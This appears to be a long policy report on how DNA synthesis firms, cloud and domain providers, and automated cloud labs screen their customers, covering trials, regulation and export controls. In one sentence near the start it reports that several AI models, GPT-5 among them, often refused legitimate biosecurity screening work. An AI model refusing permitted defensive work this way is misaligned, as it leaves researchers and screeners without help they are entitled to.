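The comparison may favor the models. The researchers refined the models' instructions over several rounds but gave the human experts an earlier version and no training for the task. They also picked tasks that suited AI, and the lead author, who decided which flags were correct, could often tell whether a model or a person had written an answer. Trained staff at a DNA company might do better than the two experts. The researchers also had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, that often refused the work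 on biosecurity grounds.

A bigger limitation is that the profiles described real scientists with public records. The main trial therefore measured how well a screener can confirm true claims. It included no impostors and few students, technicians or others whose names seldom appear in publications.

The researchers ran one small test with an invented customer, adapted from a profile by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organisation. All ten set-ups caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a false claim about the customer's institution. One profile is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result suggests that a company using these tools should have someone confirm important claims with the institution, using contact details that the customer did not supply.

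The researchers want people to keep deciding whether to ship an order, refuse it or ask for more information, but they did not test how well people decide when given a model's report. A busy reviewer might approve whatever the model has cleared, and the reported cost covers only about 70 seconds of review.

### Tests with invented customers

The most direct way to learn whether screening stops bad customers is to send companies realistic orders from invented customers, much as political scientists did with banks. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to do this in 2024 and 2025. A team of biologists would create customers with different attributes and sequences with different levels of risk, then order the sequences through companies' normal systems. This would test the whole process, including what staff do after the software flags an order.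 EBRC planned to describe the weaknesses in an anonymised report and help companies that needed to improve.

EBRC does not appear to have published any results. It may have good reason to keep the details private, because a public list of careless suppliers would help anyone looking for one. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, which funds the tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* lists as one of their goals for 2030 that a bad actor shouldn't easily be able to identify which providers might let an order through. But overall figures would reveal much less, and without them outsiders cannot tell how often customer checks fail.

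Sentinel Bio also wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It wants 90 percent of them to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, but it sets no similar target for recognising a bad customer.

Earlier studies leave the same gap. Epstein's team cite interviews with 18 companies which found that DNA suppliers claim to treat every purchase as potentially dangerous but vary widely in how they screen. In the best-known purchasing test, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, but the IGSC objected that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If so, the test shows little about how they would have treated a stranger.

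### Why certification covers only part of screening

A certificate is meaningful only if the examiner has a test with known answers, which is possible for sequence screening. An examiner can give every screening tool the same set of sequences, without the answers, and count how many dangerous ones each tool catches and how many harmless ones it flags. This became practical once specialists agreed on a minimum set of sequences that every responsible company should flag. They still disagree about many others, but the minimum set is enough to identify a tool that doesn't work.

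DNA makers have no agreed minimum for customer screening. Carter and her colleagues conclude that the standards are not yet settled or uniform enough for anyone to certify a company's compliance. The evidence a company should ask for depends partly on the customer's country. In some countries, everyone who works with engineered DNA has a government licence, while others issue no such licence. Two careful companies could therefore reasonably reach different decisions about the same customer, perhaps because one has dealt with the customer's institution before.

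Carter's team propose starting with a few warning signs that should always lead to more questions, such as an attempt to stay anonymous, a home delivery address or a name on the United Nations sanctions list. The standard would specify what a company must establish and let it accept different evidence in different countries. An examiner could then identify companies that do no meaningful customer screening. A company could pass such a test and still be deceived by a well-prepared liar, so examiners would also need something like EBRC's invented customers.

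Another approach is to replace some of the judgement with approvals that a computer can verify. SecureDNA, a sequence-screening system, has a pilot scheme that links a biosafety officer's approval to the sequence check. Testing whether a company recognises a valid approval is much easier than testing whether its staff judge customers well, although the officer still has to make a sound decision.

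EBRC has urged the US government to treat customer checks as seriously as sequence checks. In its response to a 2025 executive order, EBRC (2025) asked for measurable standards for every part of screening and for stress tests run by trusted third parties.

### The law in December 2026

In July 2026, no country explicitly required DNA makers to screen their customers, according to the paper on the AI trial. But under other laws, a company can be liable if it supplies certain regulated sequences to someone who isn't authorised to have them, or exports them without a licence.

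The United States has relied mainly on conditions attached to research money. Its 2024 framework was meant to require federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from companies that declared they followed its rules. The requirement was due to begin in late April 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was due that August and arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, researchers told Epstein and his co-authors that they were unsure which guidance applied.

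The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, these suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. They must also send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

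NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that violators of the policy can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

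NIST will also write the standards and run adversarial tests on screening services and suppliers. It will have to decide what counts as an adequate customer check, which the four earlier sets of guidance left largely to companies. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but warned that NIST has a lot to do in little time, with uncertain funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

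The policy doesn't cover buyers who receive no federal research money. Suppliers might screen them anyway, since running two systems is awkward. Before the policy appeared, Epstein's team predicted that almost all companies would adopt whatever the National Institutes of Health required, because it distributes most federal life sciences funding. NTI is less confident, because a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A customer refused elsewhere would look for such a supplier, so wide adoption among the large companies may not be enough to stop that customer.

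Congress could close this gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which was introduced in the Senate in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen for sequences of concern and verify that customers who order them are legitimate. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and NTI wants the sponsors to agree on a single version for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Major American DNA makers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) argue that a universal rule would also put suppliers on an equal footing.

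Under Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, suppliers should verify identity on every order and have customers update their details every 18 months. Depending on the pathogen, customers may also have to prove they are legally allowed to have the sequence. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. These would require suppliers to assess whether customers have a legitimate need for sequences of concern or benchtop machines, but the act was still a draft in July 2026.

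*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep their access to the US market, even without an international agreement.

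## How do cloud computing companies deal with abusive customers?

Cloud computing companies do most of their screening after the sale. Customers expect to use a rented server within minutes, which leaves less time for questions than a DNA maker has when it can hold a parcel. Providers therefore ask for little at sign-up, watch for signs of abuse, and suspend accounts that cause trouble. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked the industry what it required of new customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that companies had no uniform set of questions but normally wanted an email address and a payment method. In the same document, the department proposed to make them ask for more.

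### Suspension after the fact

Cloud providers find abusive customers through automated monitoring and complaints from outsiders. The best measurements of how well this works come from a related business, the sale of domain names (website addresses). Companies called registrars sell the names, and an organisation called a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com or .dk. Like cloud providers, registrars sell cheaply and quickly to strangers, and some also rent out servers.

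In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied 14,474 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing, which uses fake websites to trick people into giving away passwords or card numbers. Once a name appeared on a public blocklist, it typically stayed online for about an hour. The researchers complained to registrars about 768 of the names, which stayed online for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for the rest. The complaints may have made no difference because many registrars already follow the blocklists. The sites were online for longer than these figures suggest, because the researchers started timing only after somebody had spotted a site and left out names that stayed online for more than a month.

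How quickly a registrar suspended domain names had almost no bearing on how many phishing sites it attracted. The researchers think that even a short-lived site can collect enough passwords to pay for itself. Nearly half of the names cost $2 or less, so a criminal who lost one could easily buy another.

Even after an abusive website has harmed some visitors, suspending the customer's account protects people who would have visited later. The server does harm for as long as it runs, and the provider can shut it down remotely. But a provider cannot cut short the harm from a drone flight that has already taken place. If the customer wanted pictures of a guarded facility, closing the account prevents the next flight, but the customer keeps the pictures. Closing the account also cannot reverse an errand a robot has completed or recover a biological sample that has left the laboratory.

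Some physical services last long enough for suspension to help. If the owner of a robot on a monthly lease can disable it remotely, the owner can cut off an abusive customer mid-lease, much as a cloud company can shut down a server. A cloud lab can halt an experiment that takes several days or refuse to ship the result. Physical services also have more time for checks beforehand. DroneDeploy's customers typically wait a week for a flight, so a one-day check need not delay it, whereas a cloud company that made customers wait a day for a server would probably lose many of them.

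### The American proposal to identify foreign customers

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department published its proposal on January 29, 2024. By then, President Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence had added more requirements.

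The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department responsible for the proposal, said foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal trade secrets, spy, and attack critical infrastructure. They could move to new servers quickly, which made them hard to track. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so investigators with a legal order could find that there was no record of the customer's name. The government also said these tactics made it harder to identify the victims.

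AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces the text of the rule. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which they would use the service
- for a company, the names of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25 percent
- the means and source of payment
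- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached the account, with the date and time of each visit

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Each provider would write its own procedures to suit its size and risks. These would include what to do if a check failed, such as refusing the account, restricting it, watching it more closely or closing it. The provider would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

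Almost all of these requirements concern identity verification. A customer would not have to show a credible reason for renting a server, and the provider would not have to examine what ran on it. The main exception, which came from Biden's order, is that providers would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

American resellers would have the same duties as the companies whose servers they sold, though they could use their suppliers' procedures instead of writing their own. Foreign resellers are harder for American regulators to reach, so the proposal would require their suppliers to make sure they identify their customers. A drone company that takes bookings through brokers could similarly require the brokers, by contract, to identify their customers.

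A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it had a good programme for deterring abuse. The exemption could cover the whole company, one type of account or a particular reseller. Some commenters on the department's early plans opposed any exemption, arguing that it would defeat the purpose of the order.

### Objections from the industry

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud companies, data centres and registrars, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to include blogging platforms and online file storage, and pointed out that a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too. The department had partly conceded this, since it expected providers to collect basic information from every new customer, but they would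 have to verify only the foreign ones.

The coalition's strongest complaint was that, three years after the original order, the government still had no reliable data on which services attackers rented, how much harm they did with them, or how much identity checks would reduce that harm. In September 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, had concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and might cause friction with allies. Several people who commented in 2021 had also doubted that the checks would stop skilled attackers.

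These doubts apply more to preventing attacks than to investigating them. One stated purpose of the rule was to help law enforcement obtain records, and accurate records can help investigators after an attack. Records are much less useful if the attacker used a stolen identity or somebody else's account.

The two sides also disagreed about cost. The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks' reviews took 31 to 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500 each. But banks have to look into a customer's business and the source of its money, and the proposal required much less. The department's estimate looks plausible for a simple case, since the human experts in the DNA screening trial did a broader set of checks in less time and for less money, but it looks too low for a company with several layers of foreign owners.

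The coalition also warned that customers would move to foreign providers and that people might give up privacy-protecting services if they had to identify themselves. It wanted the government to support better attack detection and work out shared standards for preventing abuse before imposing identity checks.

### What became of the proposal

The proposed customer identification checks had not become law by July 16, 2026. On that date, eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the federal rules on commerce and trade, listed no such rule for IaaS among its technology supply chain regulations. The proposal would have become Subpart D of those regulations, which now covers connected vehicles.

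The order behind the proposal remains in force, at least in part. A presidential notice of March 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed the 2021 order among the measures against it. The notice also noted that Biden's AI order, the source of the reporting duty for large AI models, was revoked in January 2025. A future administration could revive the identity checks without a new order, but American cloud companies currently have no general federal duty to perform them.

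### Denmark's identity checks

Denmark has before-and-after figures, which the American debate lacked. In November 2017, a study for DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk domains, found 3,075 online shops that were probably scams, or 6.73 percent of all active .dk shops. Such shops sell counterfeit goods or collect card details to misuse. The registry then tightened its identity checks, and by the end of March 2018 the number had fallen to 475, or 1.03 percent. After further checks on foreign customers, about 50 remained, or 0.12 percent, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

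Danes have to prove who they are with the national electronic identity system, and the registry compares the result with official registers of people and businesses. Foreign customers have no Danish electronic identity, so staff assess each one's risk and ask for identity documents when it seems high, according to *April 2024* (2024) by Punktum dk, the company that now runs the registry. Banks struggled to apply this risk-based approach in the shell-company experiments.

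The fall was too large and too sudden to be a coincidence, but some of it came from clearing out old scams rather than deterring new ones. The registry checked existing owners as well as new ones, and closed the names of those who could not or would not identify themselves. The figures do not show how many new scams the checks deterred. Honest shopkeepers do not seem to have left in large numbers, because the published percentages imply that the number of active shops stayed at around 46,000 between the first two counts.

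Abuse of .dk names is still rare. Punktum dk's *Rapport om sikkerhed på .dk* reports that only seven of more than 3,500 names on the Danish telecom industry's blocklists ended in .dk. The registry still acts against abuse after sign-up. In 2025 it contacted 953 owners whose names were being misused, and Punktum dk says the abuse usually stopped soon afterwards. Owners who had not already passed a full identity check then had to pass one. Some of these owners may have been honest people whose websites had been hacked, which no check at sign-up could have prevented.

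Other countries have achieved similar results without Denmark's system. DNS Research Federation's *Habits of excellence* (2023) compared the share of domain names used for phishing, spam or malicious software in 2022. The rate was 0.02 percent for .dk and 0.03 percent for the German, Czech and Dutch endings. The .eu registry, which used electronic identity checks, had a rate of 0.07 percent, a little above the average for the European Union's endings. The researchers concluded that it was too early to say how much electronic identity checks reduce abuse. Their data did not cover scam shops as such, so Denmark's checks may have solved a problem that this comparison would miss.

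### Where the abusers went

The Danish studies counted only .dk shops, so they cannot show whether the scammers gave up or moved to other domains. But *Trust in .dk domain names through security*, by the .dk registry Punktum dk, says that identity verification helps prevent fraud because fraudsters often choose other domains.

The Chinese case is better documented. In 2007 and 2008 China's registry sold .cn names for one yuan, or about 10 to 15 US cents, and they became popular with spammers. In December 2009 it began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) tracked the names that appeared in spam before and after the change. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once and used up their existing stock over the next six weeks. By mid-January they were registering Russian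 .ru names as fast as they had once registered .cn names, and the total volume of spam had not changed.

The price rose along with the paperwork, so nobody can tell which drove the spammers away. Either way, they left China's registry, but the problem did not shrink worldwide. The result depended on how easily spammers could switch, since there were about 270 domain endings at the time and one suited them nearly as well as another. A customer whom a cloud lab refuses has only a handful of other firms to try, and might have nowhere to go if all of them made similar checks. Someone looking for a drone pilot or an errand worker has a much wider choice.

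### Which practices attract abuse

Nosyk and her co-authors also tried to work out why criminals prefer some registrars to others. They built a statistical model of how many phishing names each combination of registrar and domain ending had, such as .com names from GoDaddy. The model estimates the effect of each practice while holding the others constant.

| Registrar's practice | Difference in phishing names |
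|---|---|
| Accepts bank transfers | 74% fewer |
| Checks that an email address or phone number works before the sale | 70% fewer |
| Restricts who can register | 63% fewer |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Offers a discount | 49% more per dollar |
| Includes free web hosting | 88% more |
| Lets software open accounts or register names | 401% more |

These are associations, and some may not be causal. The same model linked free security certificates with 81 percent fewer phishing names, although most phishing sites use such certificates and criminals should welcome free ones. Registrars that offer them probably differ in other ways the model did not capture, and so could the six of the 31 registrars that check phone numbers.

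A registrar could also reduce phishing by making its service so inconvenient that honest customers stay away too. To test for this, the researchers compared the phishing names with about 15,400 harmless ones. Where registration was restricted, the odds that a name was malicious were about 19 percent lower. The restrictions therefore seem to deter criminals more than honest customers, but the effect is much smaller than the 63 percent in the table suggests.

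The figure for automated access is most relevant to companies that want AI agents to place orders. Phishers need many domain names because each one lasts only a short time, and software lets them buy in bulk. Someone planning a single harmful drone flight has less to gain from automation. It would be more useful to someone who wanted to open many accounts or keep trying providers until one accepted a request. A company could still accept orders from software while requiring a person to open the account. GoDaddy took a step in this direction in 2024 by limiting some of its automated tools to established customers.

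The researchers tried to buy domain names that imitated Microsoft and Facebook login pages, stopping before payment, and only two registrars blocked the orders. This is discouraging because checking a name for a famous brand is much easier than judging an experiment or a flight plan.

### Verified access to AI models

Like cloud companies, AI companies began by letting customers sign up quickly and suspending abusive ones later, but they have started to check some users before giving them sensitive capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models in their own software. Someone from the organisation has to show a government identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new company name.

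Companies then began to link checks to particular uses. People look for flaws in a program the same way whether they plan to fix them or exploit them, so a model that refuses every suspicious request also blocks the people who defend computer systems. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity and get fewer refusals. Anthropic followed in April with its Cyber Verification Program, for people doing legitimate work that its safeguards might otherwise block, such as testing a client's defences.

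These schemes resemble the DNA makers' system of basic and fuller checks. They also let the company keep monitoring customers after granting access, because every request passes through its computers. A drone company could similarly let new customers book ordinary roof surveys at once but ask for more evidence before a flight near a prison or power station. It would need to decide which flights were sensitive, and it would see far less of what a verified customer did with the results.

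## What do automated laboratories check now, and what could they check?

An automated laboratory can keep checking a customer more easily than a drone company can, because the work takes place on the laboratory's own machines. Few providers have published their rules, so it is hard to find out whether anyone at these laboratories checks the instructions and results for signs of harm.

### How many laboratories sell access

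In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide. In March 2026 a biosecurity researcher, responding to a podcast guest's estimate of dozens or perhaps a hundred, argued that most of RAND's 15 are internal platforms that outside scientists cannot hire. The researcher named three main sellers: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. Strateos had been shifting from hosting laboratories to installing its software at clients' sites. A few other companies call themselves cloud labs but offer more specialised and less automated services.

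The two counts are compatible, because RAND counted organisations that run such laboratories and the researcher counted those that sell access. The researcher's smaller count matters more for customer screening, because a company that runs experiments only for its own scientists already knows who they are.

The sellers have also tended to know their customers fairly well. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each company has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff help customers adapt their protocols to the instruments. The researcher expects that anyone who tried to make a pathogen this way would face awkward questions from the provider.

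Some orders, such as Ginkgo's $25 bacterial pictures, now need little more than a web checkout. The buyer controls only the image, so the company can assess the biology once for all orders. Ginkgo's main service gives customers more freedom. In March, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened it to researchers through a web browser, with remote access to more than 70 instruments. The customer submits a protocol, and an AI agent assesses whether the laboratory can run it and estimates the price. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports that the service began with protocols the company had already certified and validated.

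Automated laboratory capacity is growing. In February, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) was expanding its Boston laboratory to more than 50 automation carts, which are modular units with their own robotic arms, and expected to add another 50 by the end of the year. In August, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced it would help equip cloud labs at the California Institute of Technology, the University of Maryland, Northwestern University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT laboratory is for teaching. The other three belong to a network to which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has committed up to $100 million, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *How AI Powered Cloud Laboratories Are Revolutionizing Scientific Discovery*.

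These university laboratories were still being planned in August, so few automated laboratories are open to outsiders yet. Once they open, many more people, including students, will be able to send instructions to a machine without negotiating a large contract.

### From contract to results

Brockmann and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), go through the steps of using a cloud lab and ask at each one whether export controls might apply. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Australia Group's lists cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, chemicals that can be used to make weapons, and some laboratory equipment, along with related software and technology. Governments can also apply a "catch-all" control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows,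 or the authorities have warned, that it may be meant for a chemical or biological weapons programme. Either the customer or the provider of a cloud lab could be the exporter, since each sends things to the other.

The first step is contracting and preparation, when the provider receives the customer's details, the experimental plan and sometimes samples. A customer who ships a listed pathogen or chemical to a laboratory in another country could need an export licence. The coded plan could in principle also count as controlled technology, though SIPRI's team think this is unlikely.

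Customers normally use the provider's design software through a website and never receive a copy, and governments disagree about whether giving a foreigner such access is an export. The software that runs a cloud lab is not on the Australia Group's lists of equipment and related software, but some countries might control AI tools that predict protein structures or design new molecules.

Help from the provider's staff may also have legal consequences, because export controls can cover technical assistance such as training or consulting. An automated service doesn't easily fit that category, but SIPRI's team think a provider might need a licence if its staff help a foreign customer design an experiment. A company that talks to its customers learns more about them, but may also take on more legal duties.

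While an experiment runs, the provider learns what its instruments and staff observe. Staff observe more in some laboratories than in others. Emerald's operators work beside the machines, whereas The Guardian reported in 2022 that magnetic conveyors and robot arms carried samples between stations at Strateos. Instruments can detect some of what a scientist at the bench would notice. Arias and Taylor give the example of monitoring the pressure in a pipette to tell whether liquid has moved. Such monitoring is meant to catch failed experiments, so it could miss a dangerous experiment that runs as planned.

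When a customer sends new instructions in response to interim data, the provider learns how the work is developing, which may reveal more about its purpose than the first plan did. Sending either the data or the instructions could count as a transfer of controlled technical data.

When the experiment ends, the customer downloads a report, and the provider sometimes ships physical products too. A listed product sent abroad could need a licence, and so could the final data, including any analysis by the provider's AI tools. By now the provider knows what the experiment produced and, if it is shipping something, where the product is going. This is its last chance to check whether the result matches what the customer said at the start.

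### Export controls and remote work

Most of what passes between a cloud lab and its customer is data, which customs officers can't inspect as they would a parcel. Export law does cover data, because the Australia Group's definition of technology includes plans, formulae and instructions. But information counts only if it is necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and basic scientific research and anything already public are exempt. Most of what a cloud lab produces is at an early stage of research, so it could fall under the research exemption. Deciding which data the law covers is difficult and has to be done case by case, and a small company may have no one qualified to do it.

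Countries also interpret the same terms differently, and SIPRI's team found no clear guidelines on how to apply the exemptions. A provider and customer in different countries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same file.

The catch-all control avoids the problem of lists, but it depends on what the exporter or the authorities know. A cloud lab has to spot the warning signs itself or hear from a government that has intelligence about the customer. Large, established companies in chemistry and biology generally understand these duties, but start-ups often have few compliance staff, and export authorities may never have contacted them.

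Other export control bodies have published advice on how companies should organise their compliance, but as of May 2025 the Australia Group had not. SIPRI's team wants governments to contact cloud labs directly, explain the rules and write guidance for them. The team cites a 2014 Canadian evaluation, which found that raising awareness was a more cost-effective way to secure compliance with biosecurity rules. Contact would also help governments, because a company that knows whom to call is more likely to report a strange inquiry.

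Customers who agree to Ginkgo Bioworks' *General Terms & Conditions* (2025) affirm that they are not on a US government list of denied parties, or owned by or acting for anyone who is. They also promise to obey US export law and not to use the company's services for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The terms date from December 2025, before Ginkgo Cloud Lab opened, and cover the company's equipment, software and services in general.

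A promise like this gives the company a legal remedy against a customer who lies, and it may make a careless customer look up the rules. It doesn't show that the customer is telling the truth. Ginkgo may well check names against the lists itself, as banks do, but this clause doesn't require it to.

### What an affiliation proves

SIPRI's team doubt that customer checks can do much in this field. A cloud lab can ask for a business address and the name of a university, but the team think it is unclear how far the lab could verify the answers. They also expect such checks to hinder individuals and small groups more than states, which can have a genuine research institute make the request.

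The first doubt seems overstated for established scientists, because public records were usually enough to confirm their posts in the trial of AI assistance for DNA makers. It may be justified for impostors. The second doubt is harder to answer, because an identity check can't show what a real institute intends to do. A provider would have to rely on examining the experiment itself and on government warnings.

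SIPRI's team think it is inherently difficult to tell legitimate research from the early stages of a covert weapons programme, because the laboratory work can be much the same. A cloud lab therefore shouldn't skip its other checks when a customer has a credible affiliation.

Some honest customers will also have little evidence to offer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that cloud labs could support "virtual" biotechnology companies, which employ scientists but have no complete laboratory of their own. Such a company may be legitimate but have no biosafety officer to sign a form. The provider might have to arrange its own safety review or ask an outside expert for one.

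Feldman and colleagues want institutions to vouch for users of biological design tools. They point out that most designs have no practical impact until someone tests them in a laboratory, which requires an institutional affiliation or a formal collaboration. A cloud lab that accepts customers with neither would weaken that assumption, and safety would depend more on the lab's own customer check.

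### What providers have disclosed

Outside accounts suggest that screening is common but not universal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) reported that most cloud labs screen orders for malicious activity, but some do not. SIPRI's team found that press coverage of the risks had led at least some providers to start screening the types of experiments customers request. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap published in July, described screening as still largely voluntary at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment.

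Cloud labs have claimed to do more than that, according to a Softnews report that appears to be a reworded version of the Guardian article. They say they review every planned experiment and can flag or reject those that look illegal or dangerous. They also argue that they can monitor users more easily than a traditional laboratory can because they record everything digitally. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, was more sceptical. She observed that the laboratories told people they worked only with trusted partners, but were also keen to widen their market.

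Emerald Cloud Lab has published more about how it protects data than about how it judges experiments. Its *Security Center* offers documents on access control, asset management and data management, some available only on request. According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on safety in automated laboratories, Emerald also authenticates its users, encrypts its communications and checks commands against authorised experiment definitions. These measures make it harder for an outsider to take over a customer's account or send the machines unauthorised commands. Whether they stop a harmful experiment depends on how Emerald decides what to authorise.

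*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains why it is important to distinguish equipment safety from biosecurity. Equipment safety deals with physical hazards, such as a robot arm hitting something, which engineers can address with sensors, limits on movement and emergency stops. Biosecurity deals with the misuse of biological knowledge and capabilities, and information can do harm even if no robot moves. The paper warns against presenting a laboratory's collision controls as a complete biosecurity policy.

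Ginkgo has published an export clause and Emerald an outline of its data security, but neither document explains how staff decide whether to accept a customer or an experiment. The companies may check a good deal in private, and they have reason not to publish detailed criteria that someone could study to evade the checks. They could still safely disclose some facts, such as whether they check every customer's identity, who can refuse an experiment and how many they refuse each year. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* lists similar items for a laboratory's own records: which requests fall under the policy, when a person has to review them, and who is accountable for the decision.

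### How much cloud labs add to the danger

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up by doing experiments and can't easily write down. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the need for this knowledge as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. CNAS fears that a cloud lab could let a terrorist group hire some of the expertise it lacks. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* adds that automation lowers the barrier for legitimate and malicious users alike, so a provider must check who its users are to help only the legitimate ones.

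Part of the worry is that cloud lab customers control the details of the work. According to a chief executive cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they can specify the exact low-level instructions, whereas customers of contract research organisations (CROs) give only general directions, such as a request to make a particular molecule. A CRO's scientists then have to work out the method, so they have more opportunity to think about what they are making.

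The biosecurity researcher who disputed the number of cloud labs thinks the present danger is overstated. Automation is most useful for testing many molecules or repeating a procedure many times. Much of the work that worries biosecurity specialists is small-scale and needs individual attention, so using a cloud lab would often take more effort than it saved. The researcher is more concerned about CROs, where people do the work by hand and can adapt to an unusual request. Cheap laboratory robots are another possible route to misuse, but their owners still need to know biology and repair the hardware when it breaks. The researcher does see a real risk that cloud labs could generate data useful for enhancing a pathogen, and favors building safeguards now.

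SIPRI's analysis falls between these positions. A cloud lab could help a state that lacked advanced laboratories, or save a small group some staff and time. But anyone planning a weapon would still have to obtain critical materials, find an effective way to spread the agent and pay for the programme. SIPRI's team also note that AI tools for biochemistry lack complete and accurate training data, partly because there is little data on failed experiments, and that no robot yet exists for some laboratory tasks.

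Much of the disagreement is about timing. The reassuring view rests partly on high prices, awkward software and long conversations with staff, but the companies are trying to make their services cheaper and simpler. If they succeed, that part of the argument will weaken, though producing and spreading a weapon will still be difficult.

The distinction between cloud labs and CROs may also matter less over time. Ginkgo says its cloud lab is available through its "contract research services", and in February it planned to move three research services onto one large automated laboratory. A rule for cloud labs alone would then depend on a distinction that the companies are giving up. The biosecurity researcher proposes treating cloud labs as CROs with less human oversight, so that the same basic duties would apply to both.

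### Reviewing materials and whole protocols

Some of the proposed safeguards come from the DNA industry. A cloud lab could adopt that industry's basic and fuller customer checks, and could also screen any DNA that it receives, makes or orders for a customer. Screening would protect the public and the lab's own staff, who need to know if a customer's samples could make them ill.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes building the sequence check into the laboratory's software. Before an experiment could run, an automatic reviewer would look for steps that make new DNA or RNA and send any protocol containing them to a screening service such as SecureDNA. Screening would not depend on customers declaring that a sequence needs it or on employees remembering to ask.

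Besides sequences and samples, an experiment involves routine steps such as mixing, warming and measuring. A reviewer who looks at these steps one at a time may learn little about what they would produce together. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype that examines the whole protocol. The program first translates the instructions into a common format, since each laboratory has its own. It then maps how the steps connect and applies a set of rules, which each laboratory can adjust. Besides biosecurity, the rules cover practical matters such as hazardous waste, shipping and whether the facility has the right equipment.

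Gault made the program at a hackathon in April 2026 as a proof of concept. Before relying on such a tool, a company would need to know how many harmful protocols it finds and how often it flags harmless ones. Protocol screening would need an agreed test set, as DNA screening has, and its developers would have to keep it private because a public collection of dangerous protocols would be a hazard.

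*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that cloud labs are best suited to experiments built from an established set of operations. This makes screening easier, because a program can interpret a limited set of commands much more reliably than a scientist's free-form notes. The companies already use software to check each protocol for other reasons. Emerald's interface catches many user errors before an experiment starts, and Ginkgo's agent assesses feasibility and cost. The companies could add a safety review at the same point, when the customer is already waiting for an answer.

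*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that automated checks handle low-risk studies that follow a template, and that human committees make the important moral judgements about complex protocols in sensitive areas. Ginkgo's certified protocols would suit the automated route, because experts could assess each template once and software could check whatever the customer changed. The provider would also have to repeat the review when a customer altered a running experiment.

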